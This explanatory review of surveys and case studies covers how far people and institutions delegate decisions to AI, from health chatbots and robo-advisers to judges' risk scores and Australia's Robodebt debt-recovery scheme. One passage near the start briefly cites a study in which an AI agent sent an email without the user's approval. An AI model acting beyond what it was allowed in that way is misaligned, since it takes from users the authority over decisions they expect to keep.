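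Stakes may still matter, because the analysis compares answers with equal trust in the AI. If serious consequences lead people to delegate less by lowering their trust in the AI, the analysis counts that whole effect as an effect of trust. It also leaves out the average differences between the nine areas, and stakes may vary most between areas. And a task such as writing a diary can be important to someone's identity even if a mistake would do little harm.

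People who wanted little or no automation could choose "The consequences of a mistake would be too serious" as a reason. This is a better measure of stakes, but Wheeler and colleagues do not report how many people chose it.

The survey also asked people who wanted at least some automation to describe how the AI should do the task. The researchers sorted 2,156 of these answers by theme. Two-thirds asked for help or collaboration, 48.0 percent asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the finished result, and about a quarter asked for both. Only 8.8 percent explicitly kept the right to review, approve or overrule what the AI did. One person, for example, wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but ask before confirming it.

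Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which an AI does much of the work and a human keeps authority over important decisions. The 8.8 percent is weak evidence that people want to keep that authority. But the question didn't mention approval, and people may not think to ask for it until an agent acts without it, as with the email in Pochampally and colleagues' study.

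### Cancer, flu and bedtime stories

In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) proposed that four factors determine what people will delegate to AI. Motivation is how much a person enjoys or values doing the task, and difficulty is the effort and skill it takes. Risk covers the chance of failure, the harm it would do and whether someone is accountable for it. Trust covers whether the AI seems able to do the task, whether it seems to act in the person's interests and whether the person needs an explanation of what it does.

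To test the framework, about 1,000 online workers each rated one of 100 tasks. Half imagined doing the task themselves, and half imagined asking someone else, such as a doctor, to do it. They chose among four arrangements, from no AI (1) to AI alone (4). Most wanted a human to lead with help from an AI, and no task's average rating rounded up to full automation.

Trust was again the best predictor. The correlation between delegation and belief in the AI's ability was 0.52 for people's own tasks and 0.59 for the expert's. People delegated less when a task seemed to need social skills (about −0.30 in both versions) or creativity (−0.22 and −0.29). In the expert version, the three measures of risk had correlations with delegation between −0.11 and −0.14, none of which was significant after Lubars and Tan corrected for the risk of false positives from testing 25 correlations.

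Nine of the medical tasks give a different impression, because they keep the doctor's job the same and change only the illness:

| Job | Flu | Depression | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Planning treatment | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Explaining the diagnosis and options | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

In every row, people are less willing to delegate for cancer than for flu. Each figure averages only about five people, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Belief in the AI's ability also fell, from 3.0 out of 5 for diagnosing flu to 2.4 for diagnosing cancer. People who want a doctor for cancer may think AI is worse at diagnosing it. That would be consistent with both the expected-loss benchmark and stakes affecting delegation through trust.

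However, the trust ratings may explain little, because trusting an AI to complete a task is close to wanting it to do the task. Researchers would also need to know why people trust it, for example because they have seen its error rate.

People sometimes refuse AI for reasons that have nothing to do with trust or risk. They wanted much less AI involvement in reading bedtime stories to their child (1.8) than in scheduling an important business meeting (3.0), even though they rated the meeting as riskier. Bedtime stories scored the same as hiring a new employee. Parents said they would be highly motivated to read to their child even if they didn't need to (4.8 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for the meeting). Time with the child is part of what a parent wants from reading, so turning down a machine that reads beautifully isn't algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

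People also disagreed widely about their own tasks. Two of the most contentious were cleaning the house and breaking up with a romantic partner.

### What workers want automated

Enjoyment also matters at work. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks they do on a computer. Workers considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared losing their job, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted an AI to do the task for them.

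Workers' average rating of how much they wanted a task automated was above 3 for 46.1 percent of the tasks. Few tasks drew a strong reaction, with 7 percent averaging at least 4 and 6 percent averaging 2 or less. The main reason for wanting automation, given in 69 percent of the favourable answers, was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) or tasks that made them worry about their jobs (−0.22). In arts, design and media, only 17.1 percent of tasks averaged above 3. Several workers there welcomed help with tedious work but wanted to create the content themselves.

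Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts which tasks AI could already do. The experts' ratings correlated only weakly (0.17) with the workers' wishes. The ratings are out of date because they assess the AI of early 2025, but the weak correlation suggests that better AI would not automatically make people want to hand over more of their work.

Shao and colleagues report that for 47.5 percent of the tasks, workers want more human involvement than experts consider necessary. This is less certain than it sounds because workers were asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so their answers may reflect what they think AI can do as much as what they want. A lawyer who answers "considerable collaboration" may want to stay in charge, or she may expect the AI to get the law wrong. Among the 28 percent of workers who reported fears or negative feelings about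 using AI, the most common concern was that it is inaccurate or unreliable (45 percent), followed by losing their jobs (23 percent).

These workers were judging tasks they know well, so their answers are more informed than most. They also have an interest in the outcome that a customer or patient doesn't share, so a radiologist and her patient might agree about a program's accuracy but disagree about whether it should replace her.

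### Medicines and matchmakers

The general public mostly judges AI as an observer. In June 2025, Kennedy and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked 5,023 American adults what role AI should play in ten areas. Most accepted at least a small role in forecasting the weather (74 percent), searching for financial crimes and for fraud in benefit claims (70 percent each), developing new medicines (66 percent) and identifying criminal suspects (61 percent). For mental health support, the share was 46 percent.

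Sixty-six percent of respondents said AI should play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 73 percent said the same about advising people on their faith in God. Sixty percent wanted it to play no role in governing the country, and 47 percent wanted it to play none in choosing jurors.

The stakes alone can't explain this order. A harmful drug can injure thousands of people and a wrongly identified suspect can go to prison, whereas a bad match may waste two people's evening. Reversibility could help explain why people accept AI in drug development, because trials give researchers a chance to catch a bad drug before it goes on sale. It doesn't explain why people object to AI matchmaking, since they can turn down a second date.

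Among people with a postgraduate degree, 85 percent said AI should have a role in developing medicines, compared with 52 percent of those with no more than a high school diploma. But majorities at every level of education rejected AI matchmaking. This pattern resembles Qin and colleagues' distinction between doubts about an AI's capability, which knowledge might change, and a wish for personal treatment, which it might not.

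Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, tried to predict how acceptable people find different uses and treatments of AI. They asked 589 Americans about 100 of these. Each person saw 12 and ticked which of five qualities applied to each: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, and reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable each use or treatment was, from 1 to 7.

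| Use of AI | Called it risky | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery | 42% | 4.89 |
| Romantic relationship with a robot | 42% | 1.89 |
| Managing personal finances | 79% | 4.25 |
| Choosing a romantic partner without other help | 75% | 2.65 |
| Driving a car with no human on board | 94% | 3.43 |
| Deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons | 94% | 1.31 |

The first four rows show uses with similar risk ratings but very different acceptability. The last two rows show a weakness in the risk rating, which records how many people saw a risk but not how large they thought it was. People were equally likely to call a driverless car and an AI with nuclear weapons risky, although the car might kill a few people and the AI millions. Decisions about launching nuclear and conventional weapons were the two least acceptable of the 100 items, so the size of the possible loss may matter a great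 deal when it is extreme.

To predict acceptability, the researchers gave each quality a weight. They multiplied each weight by the share of people who ticked that quality, then added the results to a fixed number.

| | Personal uses | Uses by organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Starting number | 3.90 | 5.92 |
| Risky | −1.04 | −1.64 |
| Beneficial | +2.72 | +1.05 |
| Dishonest | −1.16 | −2.27 |
| Unnatural | −1.59 | −2.62 |
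| Reduces accountability | −0.11 | −0.99 |

Consider an employer that lets AI make hiring decisions without human review. This seemed risky to 64 percent of people, beneficial to 45 percent, dishonest to 27 percent, unnatural to 51 percent and likely to reduce accountability to 68 percent. The predicted rating is

5.92 − (1.64 × 0.64) + (1.05 × 0.45) − (2.27 × 0.27) − (2.62 × 0.51) − (0.99 × 0.68) = 2.72.

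The actual rating was 2.73. Hiring was among the cases the researchers used to set the weights, which makes a close match easier. In a stricter test, they predicted each of the 100 items from a formula based on the other 99, and the predictions accounted for 91.4 percent of the variation in average acceptability. A formula with only risk and benefit accounted for 69.6 percent.

The weights for benefit in organisations and for accountability in personal uses could be due to chance. Accountability probably matters more when an organisation uses AI because an applicant rejected by an AI may have nobody to complain to, while someone who lets an AI buy her groceries can blame herself for a wrong order.

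The 91.4 percent overstates how well the framework explains people's judgments. The same people ticked the qualities and rated acceptability, so someone who found robot romance repellent could express this by ticking "unnatural" and again by giving a low rating. Eriksson and colleagues addressed the problem by averaging the views of people who found a use acceptable with the views of those who didn't, giving both sides equal weight. The formula then accounted for 46.6 percent of the variation, which is still substantial. Even so, the label "unnatural" may restate people's objection more than it explains it.

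All of these surveys took place in the United States. Eriksson and colleagues compare their results with a German survey by Brauner and colleagues, which covered 71 scenarios. Perceived benefits influenced the Germans' overall judgments more than perceived risks did. The same was true of the Americans' judgments of personal uses, but perceived risks had more influence on their judgments of organisational uses. Because the two surveys covered different scenarios, they can't show whether Germans and Americans would delegate different decisions.

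### Wanting to know

People do seem more likely to want to know about an AI's involvement when the stakes are higher. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* asked 3,488 adults when a doctor's office should tell them it is using AI. The share who wanted to know was 81 percent for both analysing scans and making a diagnosis, 72 percent for taking notes during an appointment, 64 percent for ordering repeat prescriptions and 56 percent for scheduling. This fits the benchmark's prediction that demand for checking rises with the stakes, although being told about an AI is only a first step towards checking it.

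In the same survey, 63 percent wanted more say over whether their doctors use AI. But 46 percent weren't sure whether their doctors had already used it, which may leave many patients unable to act on their stated preferences.

### Answers that cost nothing

Most of these questions ask people to imagine something they haven't tried. Wheeler and colleagues told participants who had never done a task to answer hypothetically, and even experienced participants had to picture an agent doing it from start to finish. Such answers can overstate or understate willingness. In about two-thirds of the answers on mental health, people wanted an AI to do at least a little of the task, but Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that only one American adult in ten uses chatbots for emotional support. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough.

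People may also have different things in mind when they read "AI". Wheeler and colleagues defined an AI agent for their participants, but someone who accepts AI in weather forecasting may be thinking of a statistical model, while someone else is thinking of a chatbot. The meaning also changes over time. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and was 52 percent again in June 2026. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so people may have been reacting to a new technology that was also called AI. For the same reason, Lubars and Tan's 2019 results are a poor guide to what people would delegate to today's agents.

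Finally, survey respondents don't face the consequences of refusing AI. Someone who tells a pollster that AI should play no role in mental health support doesn't have to say who should provide that support instead, or how long a patient should wait for it. Respondents also don't have to pay the amounts they name. In Wheeler and colleagues' study, half of the amounts participants offered for having a task automated once were $10 or less, but the highest was $200,000.

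A more informative survey would describe the alternative to the algorithm, such as a therapist who charges $150 and has a six-week waiting list, and vary the price and the wait to see when people switch. None of these surveys did that or asked whether a mistake could be undone.

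## What people hand over when the choice is theirs

Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash is only taking advice, but if she cancels a doctor's appointment because the chatbot said the rash was harmless, she has come close to delegating the decision. Most figures on AI use don't separate these two cases, so it is misleading to compare those figures directly with what people tell pollsters they would refuse.

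### Asking a chatbot about health

Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report that 34 percent of American adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. The most common reasons were getting information quickly (28 percent of all adults) and finding the cause of symptoms (25 percent). Much of this use begins after a doctor is already involved, since 22 percent of adults wanted to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 20 percent wanted help with lab results.

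Other independent polls give similar figures. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 32 percent of adults had asked an AI about their physical or mental health in the past year, while 80 percent had asked a health professional. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, describe a late-2025 Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults, 25 percent of whom had ever asked an AI about their health. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases in use among first-time users and people aged 45 and over.

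OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports a much higher figure from the company's own survey, in which three in five American adults said they had used AI for their "health or healthcare" in the past three months. Some may have been counting help with insurance bills, and OpenAI has an interest in a large number, so the independent polls are a safer guide to how common this is.

Company records are more useful for showing volume. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions. The figure was 230 million in January 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot Health* claims that the company's products receive over 50 million consumer health questions a day.

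Not all of these questions are requests for medical advice. In *How people use Copilot for Health* (2026), Microsoft researchers Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 500,000 health conversations with the company's chatbot by purpose. General information, such as how a medicine works, made up 40.7 percent. About 19 percent concerned personal symptoms or conditions, and the researchers think the true share is higher because people can ask about their own illness in general terms. Academic work and medical paperwork made up another 21 percent, and students who use the chatbot to revise for an anatomy exam aren't trusting it with their health.

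One in seven conversations about personal symptoms or conditions concerned someone other than the user, such as a child, partner or ageing parent. A mother who asks about her son's fever is making a decision that affects him. Polls that ask adults about "your health" may miss this kind of use.

### Going without a doctor

People come closest to handing over the decision about whether to see a doctor at all. Fifteen percent of adults in Kikuchi and colleagues' survey and 16 percent in KFF's had used AI to help them decide. In the Gallup survey, 14 percent of recent users said that AI's information or advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. The question, in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, is limited to a provider "you otherwise would have seen", so it excludes people who would never have gone, provided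 they can judge what they would have done.

Raynes and Maese translate this into 14 million adults, but that total is hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. If 14 million people are 14 percent of recent users, there must be about 100 million recent users. Yet West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) estimates that just over 66 million people have ever asked AI about health. Perhaps more people counted themselves as users when asked about the past month, since many use the AI summaries that appear in web searches. The share, one recent user in seven, is a safer figure than the total.

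KFF found that 58 percent of people who had consulted AI about their physical health later saw a doctor or other provider. Among those who had asked about mental health, only 42 percent later saw a mental health professional. The rest weren't necessarily neglecting their health, since simple questions about topics like nutrition don't require an appointment. In the Gallup survey, 59 percent of recent users had asked about nutrition or exercise.

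Whether skipping a visit is a mistake depends on how well the chatbot and its user can tell serious problems from trivial ones. The evidence is not very reassuring. Costa-Gomes and colleagues cite research in which chatbots failed to identify how severe a problem was, and another study in which people using a language model were sometimes no better than people without one at identifying a condition and choosing what to do. Newer models may do better. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, available to free users, made "meaningful gains" in recognising when someone may need urgent care, but the company was assessing its own product. Eleven percent of the recent users Gallup surveyed said that AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe.

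Some users do seem to weigh the stakes. An assistant principal who sometimes works 70-hour weeks told PBS that she doesn't necessarily have time for a doctor if the problem is "something that I feel is minor". This fits the expected-loss benchmark, as long as she doesn't mistake a serious problem for a minor one.

A chatbot can also correct that kind of misjudgment. OpenAI tells the story of a woman in Indonesia whose family blamed her sudden loss of vision on fatigue. Her daughter described the symptoms to ChatGPT, which warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke, and the woman went to hospital. OpenAI chose the story, so it doesn't show how often chatbots lead people to go to hospital when they would otherwise have stayed at home. The surveys count only the visits people skipped, and a fair assessment would also need to count the visits they made because of AI.

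### Refusing AI in the clinic and using it at home

People are more guarded in what they say about AI in medicine. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 1,000 adults in which 62.9 percent would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines. Majorities also wanted only a human to handle emotional support and the question of whether they needed a medicine. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* likewise reports that people are generally open to AI doing medical tasks but largely don't want it to work without human oversight.

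Acceptance seems to have fallen while use rose. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that 42 percent of adults were open to AI as part of their care in January 2026, down from 52 percent in 2024.

| What people report | Share | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Using a chatbot for health (Kikuchi and colleagues) | 34% of adults | Advice |
| Using one to help decide whether to see a doctor (Kikuchi and colleagues) | 15% of adults | Advice |
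| Skipping a visit in the past 30 days because of AI (Raynes and Maese) | 14% of recent users | Acting on advice without a clinician |
| Being open to AI as part of their care (Ohio State Wexner Medical Center) | 42% of adults | AI in the care they receive |
| Trusting only a human to adjust medicines (Verasight) | 63% of adults | Delegation |

These figures don't contradict each other. The 34 percent who use chatbots could all be among the 42 percent who are open to AI. Asking ChatGPT about side effects is also consistent with insisting that a doctor set the dose. Many participants in Bigman and Gray's surgery experiment similarly wanted a doctor who had a computer's advice.

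Ohio State's medical center reports from its survey that 51 percent of adults had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional. That would show a real conflict if it were right, but it is hard to reconcile with a poll KFF ran five weeks later, in which only 32 percent of adults had asked AI about their health at all in the past year. Most of KFF's respondents came from a panel belonging to SSRS, the firm that had also conducted Ohio State's survey. Ohio State's figure for using AI to understand symptoms, 62 percent, is also more than twice KFF's. Both of Ohio State's percentages probably describe only people who use AI.

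Even so, half of AI users would be a lot. But "important" is the respondent's own description of the decision, and could cover anything from starting a diet to stopping a drug. Ravi Tripathi, the center's chief health informatics officer, warned against relying on AI because it is inaccurate 2 percent of the time, but he gave no error rate for doctors, which a patient would also need.

Hospital AI and a chatbot at home also differ in who is in charge. When a hospital uses AI, somebody else has chosen the program and decided what to do with its output. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 53 percent of adults said they had little or no say over whether their providers use it. At home, the same patient picks the chatbot, words the question and can ignore the answer. A wish to stay in control would explain why she is comfortable with the chatbot and wary of the hospital's AI. Control hardly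 mattered in Schaap and colleagues' £1 investment, but people may care more about control over their own bodies.

### Investments, disputes and taxis

Automated investment services, or robo-advisers, involve more delegation than chatbots because many buy and sell for the customer. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied clients of an Indian brokerage that began offering a program to design their share portfolios. The clients who took it up were demographically similar to those who didn't, but they had more money invested, traded more and already earned better returns for the risk they took.

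Clients who had owned only a few different shares benefited most. Their portfolios became more varied and less volatile, and performed better. Those who already held more than ten different shares mainly traded more, with no improvement on average. Clients' willingness to use the program was therefore a poor indicator of whether they needed it.

Some large services combine human and algorithmic advice. Vanguard's Personal Advisor, for instance, manages portfolios largely by algorithm but gives clients a human to talk to. The popularity of these hybrids doesn't show whether clients want the human's judgment or just someone to call when the market falls.

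In law, the American Arbitration Association, which runs a private alternative to the courts, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handles construction disputes argued entirely in writing, and both sides must agree to use it. The AI analyses the documents and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing the award. This is about level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, since no award is issued without human approval. The parties don't give up a hearing, because these disputes wouldn't have one anyway. But courts seldom overturn an arbitrator's award, so firms that consent are accepting a decision they probably can't undo.

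People without lawyers also use chatbots' work in court, sometimes with bad results. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a database of rulings in which courts dealt with invented citations and other AI errors, and many of the cases involve people representing themselves. The database includes only errors that somebody caught, so it can't show how many litigants use a chatbot without trouble. Like the patient who stays at home, litigants who rely on a chatbot without a lawyer act on advice that no professional has checked.

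A passenger in a driverless taxi delegates far more completely, and a crash can do permanent harm. In early 2025, the American Automobile Association found that only 13 percent of US drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in one, while about six in ten were afraid to. That April, Waymo's parent company Alphabet reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week. This ridership is consistent with the survey. Even if every ride in a week had a different passenger, the riders would make up less than a tenth of one percent of Americans, far fewer people than the 13 percent of drivers who were willing.

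Support for driverless taxis seems to have grown in San Francisco, where people see the cars every day. In polls by GrowSF, a local political group, it rose from under half of voters in 2023 to about two-thirds in 2025. Familiarity may be the reason, but the taxis on the road also changed, because Waymo's rival Cruise stopped operating after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Some voters may also support the taxis without being willing to ride in them.

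### Price, speed and the lack of a human

People may use an algorithm they don't much like because of cost. Nineteen percent of the AI health users KFF surveyed said that being unable to afford a provider was a major reason, as did 32 percent of those with household incomes below $40,000. The income gap was wider in the Gallup survey, where 32 percent of recent users in households earning under $24,000 had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2 percent in households earning $180,000 or more. According to HealthDay (2026), 27 percent of recent users didn't want to pay for a visit.

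Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48 percent of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28 percent of lower-income adults. If cost were the main reason people used them, poorer people should use them more. Richer people may use chatbots more for everything, which would hide the effect of price. Still, cost explains why some people use AI in place of a doctor much better than it explains why so many people use it at all.

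Speed is a more common reason. Sixty-five percent of KFF's users said a major reason was wanting quick or immediate information. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside normal clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. Those hours cover nine of every 24, so seven in ten is only slightly above the 63 percent or so that would fall outside them if people asked questions at a steady rate around the clock.

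Costa-Gomes and colleagues have better evidence, because they compared different kinds of question. Symptoms and emotional problems made up a larger share of conversations in the evening and at night than in the morning, while paperwork made up a smaller share. This fits the idea that people ask a chatbot when they can't reach a clinician. Another possible explanation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that people have more time to dwell on their problems after work.

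The effect of lacking a human alternative is clearest in mental health. Thirty percent of uninsured adults had asked AI about it, compared with 14 percent of insured adults, but insurance made no difference to whether people asked about physical health. Uninsured people also tend to be younger, which may account for part of the gap. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people wanted less automation in mental health than in any other area. So some of the people who confide in a chatbot probably do so because they can't get human help, and their use of it is weak evidence that they prefer it.

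Among people under 30 who use AI for health, 38 percent said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6 percent of users aged 50 and over. In the Gallup survey, 21 percent of recent users had turned to AI because a provider had made them feel dismissed or ignored.

### Privacy, experience and who chooses to use AI

People's words and behaviour conflict most sharply over privacy. In KFF's poll, 77 percent of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools, yet 41 percent of those who had used AI for health had uploaded details such as test results or doctors' notes. Even among those who had uploaded such information, 65 percent said they were concerned. Only a quarter were "very" concerned, however, so most of those with concerns were moderately worried and wanted an answer more.

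Privacy can also be a reason to choose the machine. Thirty-six percent of the AI users KFF surveyed said a major reason for using it was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. In Kikuchi and colleagues' survey, 18 percent of all adults used chatbots for health information they were uncomfortable talking about. A man with an embarrassing symptom may trust his doctor more than the chatbot company with his data, but still find it easier to ask the chatbot. West Health reports, however, that most people still prefer a provider for sensitive conversations.

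People who have used AI trust it much more than people who haven't. KFF found that 69 percent of people who had asked AI about their physical health trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18 percent of those who had not. Good experiences may have made users more trusting, or people who already trusted AI may have been more likely to try it. None of these polls followed the same people over time, so they can't separate the two explanations. The fall in openness that Ohio State measured is a reason to doubt that familiarity always makes people more accepting of AI in the clinic.

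Reported trust also depends on how pollsters ask about it. A third of recent users in Gallup's poll said they trusted AI's health information, about half of KFF's figure. But Gallup counted neutral answers separately, and another third neither trusted nor distrusted the information. Four percent trusted it strongly, while 14 percent had skipped a doctor's visit because of it, so at least ten of every 14 people who skipped a visit did so without strong trust. They may have judged that moderately reliable advice was good enough for their problem, or that seeing a doctor was too much trouble.

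Finally, people choose whether to use AI, so its users tend to view it more favourably than the public as a whole. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60 percent of people who were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21 percent of those who were more concerned. Much of the apparent gap between what the public says and what it does therefore comes from comparing the opinions of one group with the behaviour of another.

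Self-selection can't account for all of it. About half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI, so the 21 percent of that group who use chatbots for health make up roughly a third of all such users. A woman can worry about what AI will do to jobs or to her children's schooling and still use a chatbot at ten in the evening to find out what her blood test means.

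## What institutions hand over on other people's behalf

A woman who asks a chatbot about her blood test can ignore the answer. She has much less choice when an insurer's software assesses her treatment, a welfare agency's program calculates that she owes money, or a judge reads a computer-generated score before setting her bail. In these cases an institution has decided to use the algorithm, and her own willingness to delegate, which most of the experiments and surveys try to measure, does not affect what happens.

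### Judges with a risk score

A risk score uses past records to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. The judge still makes the final decision. In the early 2000s, Virginia courts began using scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies, aiming to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) measured the effects.

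They first compared offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for a recommendation to avoid jail. These offenders are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their sentences should come from the recommendation. Those who just qualified for it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But judges often rejected the advice, and fewer than half of all offenders with the recommendation avoided jail.

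Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect on sentencing by taking the change in outcomes for offenders who were eligible for scoring and subtracting the change for those who weren't. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as a general fall in crime, provided that the groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. The overall rate of incarceration for nonviolent offenders stayed the same. Jail time shifted from people with low scores to people with high ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

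Part of the explanation is defendants' age. Young people reoffend more, so the formula gives them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may have estimated the risk correctly and decided that a teenager is less to blame. The formula leaves out blame, the kind of narrowness that Dietvorst and Bartels' participants disliked in algorithms.

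Judges' discretion is harder to defend when it comes to race. The scores had no detectable effect on racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

### Advice that protects the judge

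A recommendation can change a decision without telling the judge anything new about the defendant. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges already saw risk scores. In June 2011, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), they also began to receive recommendations, but only for defendants whose scores were below a cut-off. Because the predictions had not changed, Albright could separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of the scores. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases.

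Albright thinks a recommendation means judges face less blame for mistakes. If a defendant commits a crime while on bail, the judge can point out that the official advice was to release him. Whoever sets the cut-off for recommending release therefore influences who is released, even though judges formally decide every case.

Virginia introduced a separate risk score for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for those at high risk, but sex offenders' sentences became shorter on average. Judges said in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for the judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score may have protected judges from political criticism for being lenient. Feier and colleagues' participants were similarly protected when a machine they had relied on failed.

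Political pressure can push judges the other way. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a competitive partisan election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate at which defendants broke the rules before trial changed little. Two people with the same record could therefore be treated differently depending on whether they were arrested shortly before or after the election.

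### Whether judges improve on the score

When a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. This makes it hard to tell whether overruling an algorithm was a mistake. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses this by comparing judges. If two judges receive similar cases and one releases more people, the outcomes of those extra releases help show what the other judge's detainees would have done.

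In the study, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of them made choices that were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. This supports Meehl's proposal to keep a record of experts' exceptions. A court could give more freedom to the judges who know when to depart from the score, although it would need many cases to identify them reliably.

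The results of a randomised trial were less favourable to the algorithm. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai and colleagues (2020) gave a judge the scores from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and withheld them in others. They chose the cases at random, so the two groups were alike on average. The scores made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the tool's recommendations did not make the judge more accurate, and that following them alone would generally have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge.

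The studies cover different courts and different algorithms, so both results can be right. The trial also examined decisions about cash bail, which do not fully determine whether a defendant goes free. Both studies mostly judge decisions by whether defendants later broke the rules. Stevenson and Doleac warn that this standard counts deliberate mercy towards the young as a prediction error, which may make judges look worse than they are.

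The same warning applies to the most optimistic estimate of what algorithms could achieve, which comes from a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues that Stevenson and Doleac cite. In the simulation, an algorithm that decided who stayed in jail before trial could reduce crime by up to 24 percent without increasing the jail population, and could also reduce racial disparities. But the simulation replaced judges with the algorithm, whereas real courts give the algorithm's output to judges, who have their own goals.

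### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme let an algorithm do much more than advise. The government program to recover overpaid welfare benefits began with a pilot in April 2015, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The welfare agency had used algorithms before, but Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* says this scheme was different because it lacked human oversight.

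The program compared the income people reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. It spread the income in the tax records evenly over time, a method called income averaging. Suppose a student works for half the year and earns A$26,000. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports earning nothing in them. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000.

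*Accountability and justice*, which made the case for a public inquiry, counts A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued some 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Other counts of the people affected are higher, such as Eureka Street's 526,000.

Robodebt has no single error rate. Averaged income was not a lawful basis for a debt, so every debt that rested on it alone was invalid, an error rate of 100 percent. Some people with invalid debts may still have been overpaid, and an official with their payslips could have worked out by how much. RNZ (2023) reports that the Royal Commission found fraud in less than 0.1 percent of cases.

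The mistake took years to correct, although people noticed it early. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. But the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019, when victims were challenging it in court. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* states that victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts had all raised concerns. Ministers had the power to stop the program, which these critics lacked, but they let it continue.

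In November 2020 the Australian government agreed to repay robodebt victims A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025) reports that, beyond their refunds, about half of the victims would have received less than A$100 from that first settlement. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on June 23, 2026, more than 11 years after the pilot began, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

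Refunds could not undo all the harm. The BBC's *Robodebt* reports that people had taken out loans, sold their cars or used up their savings to pay false debts, and the inquiry found that the scheme had caused suicides. A debt of A$4,000 can be a severe and irreversible loss for someone living on benefits who has a few weeks to pay, even though it might look moderate and reversible to an official who designs a recovery program.

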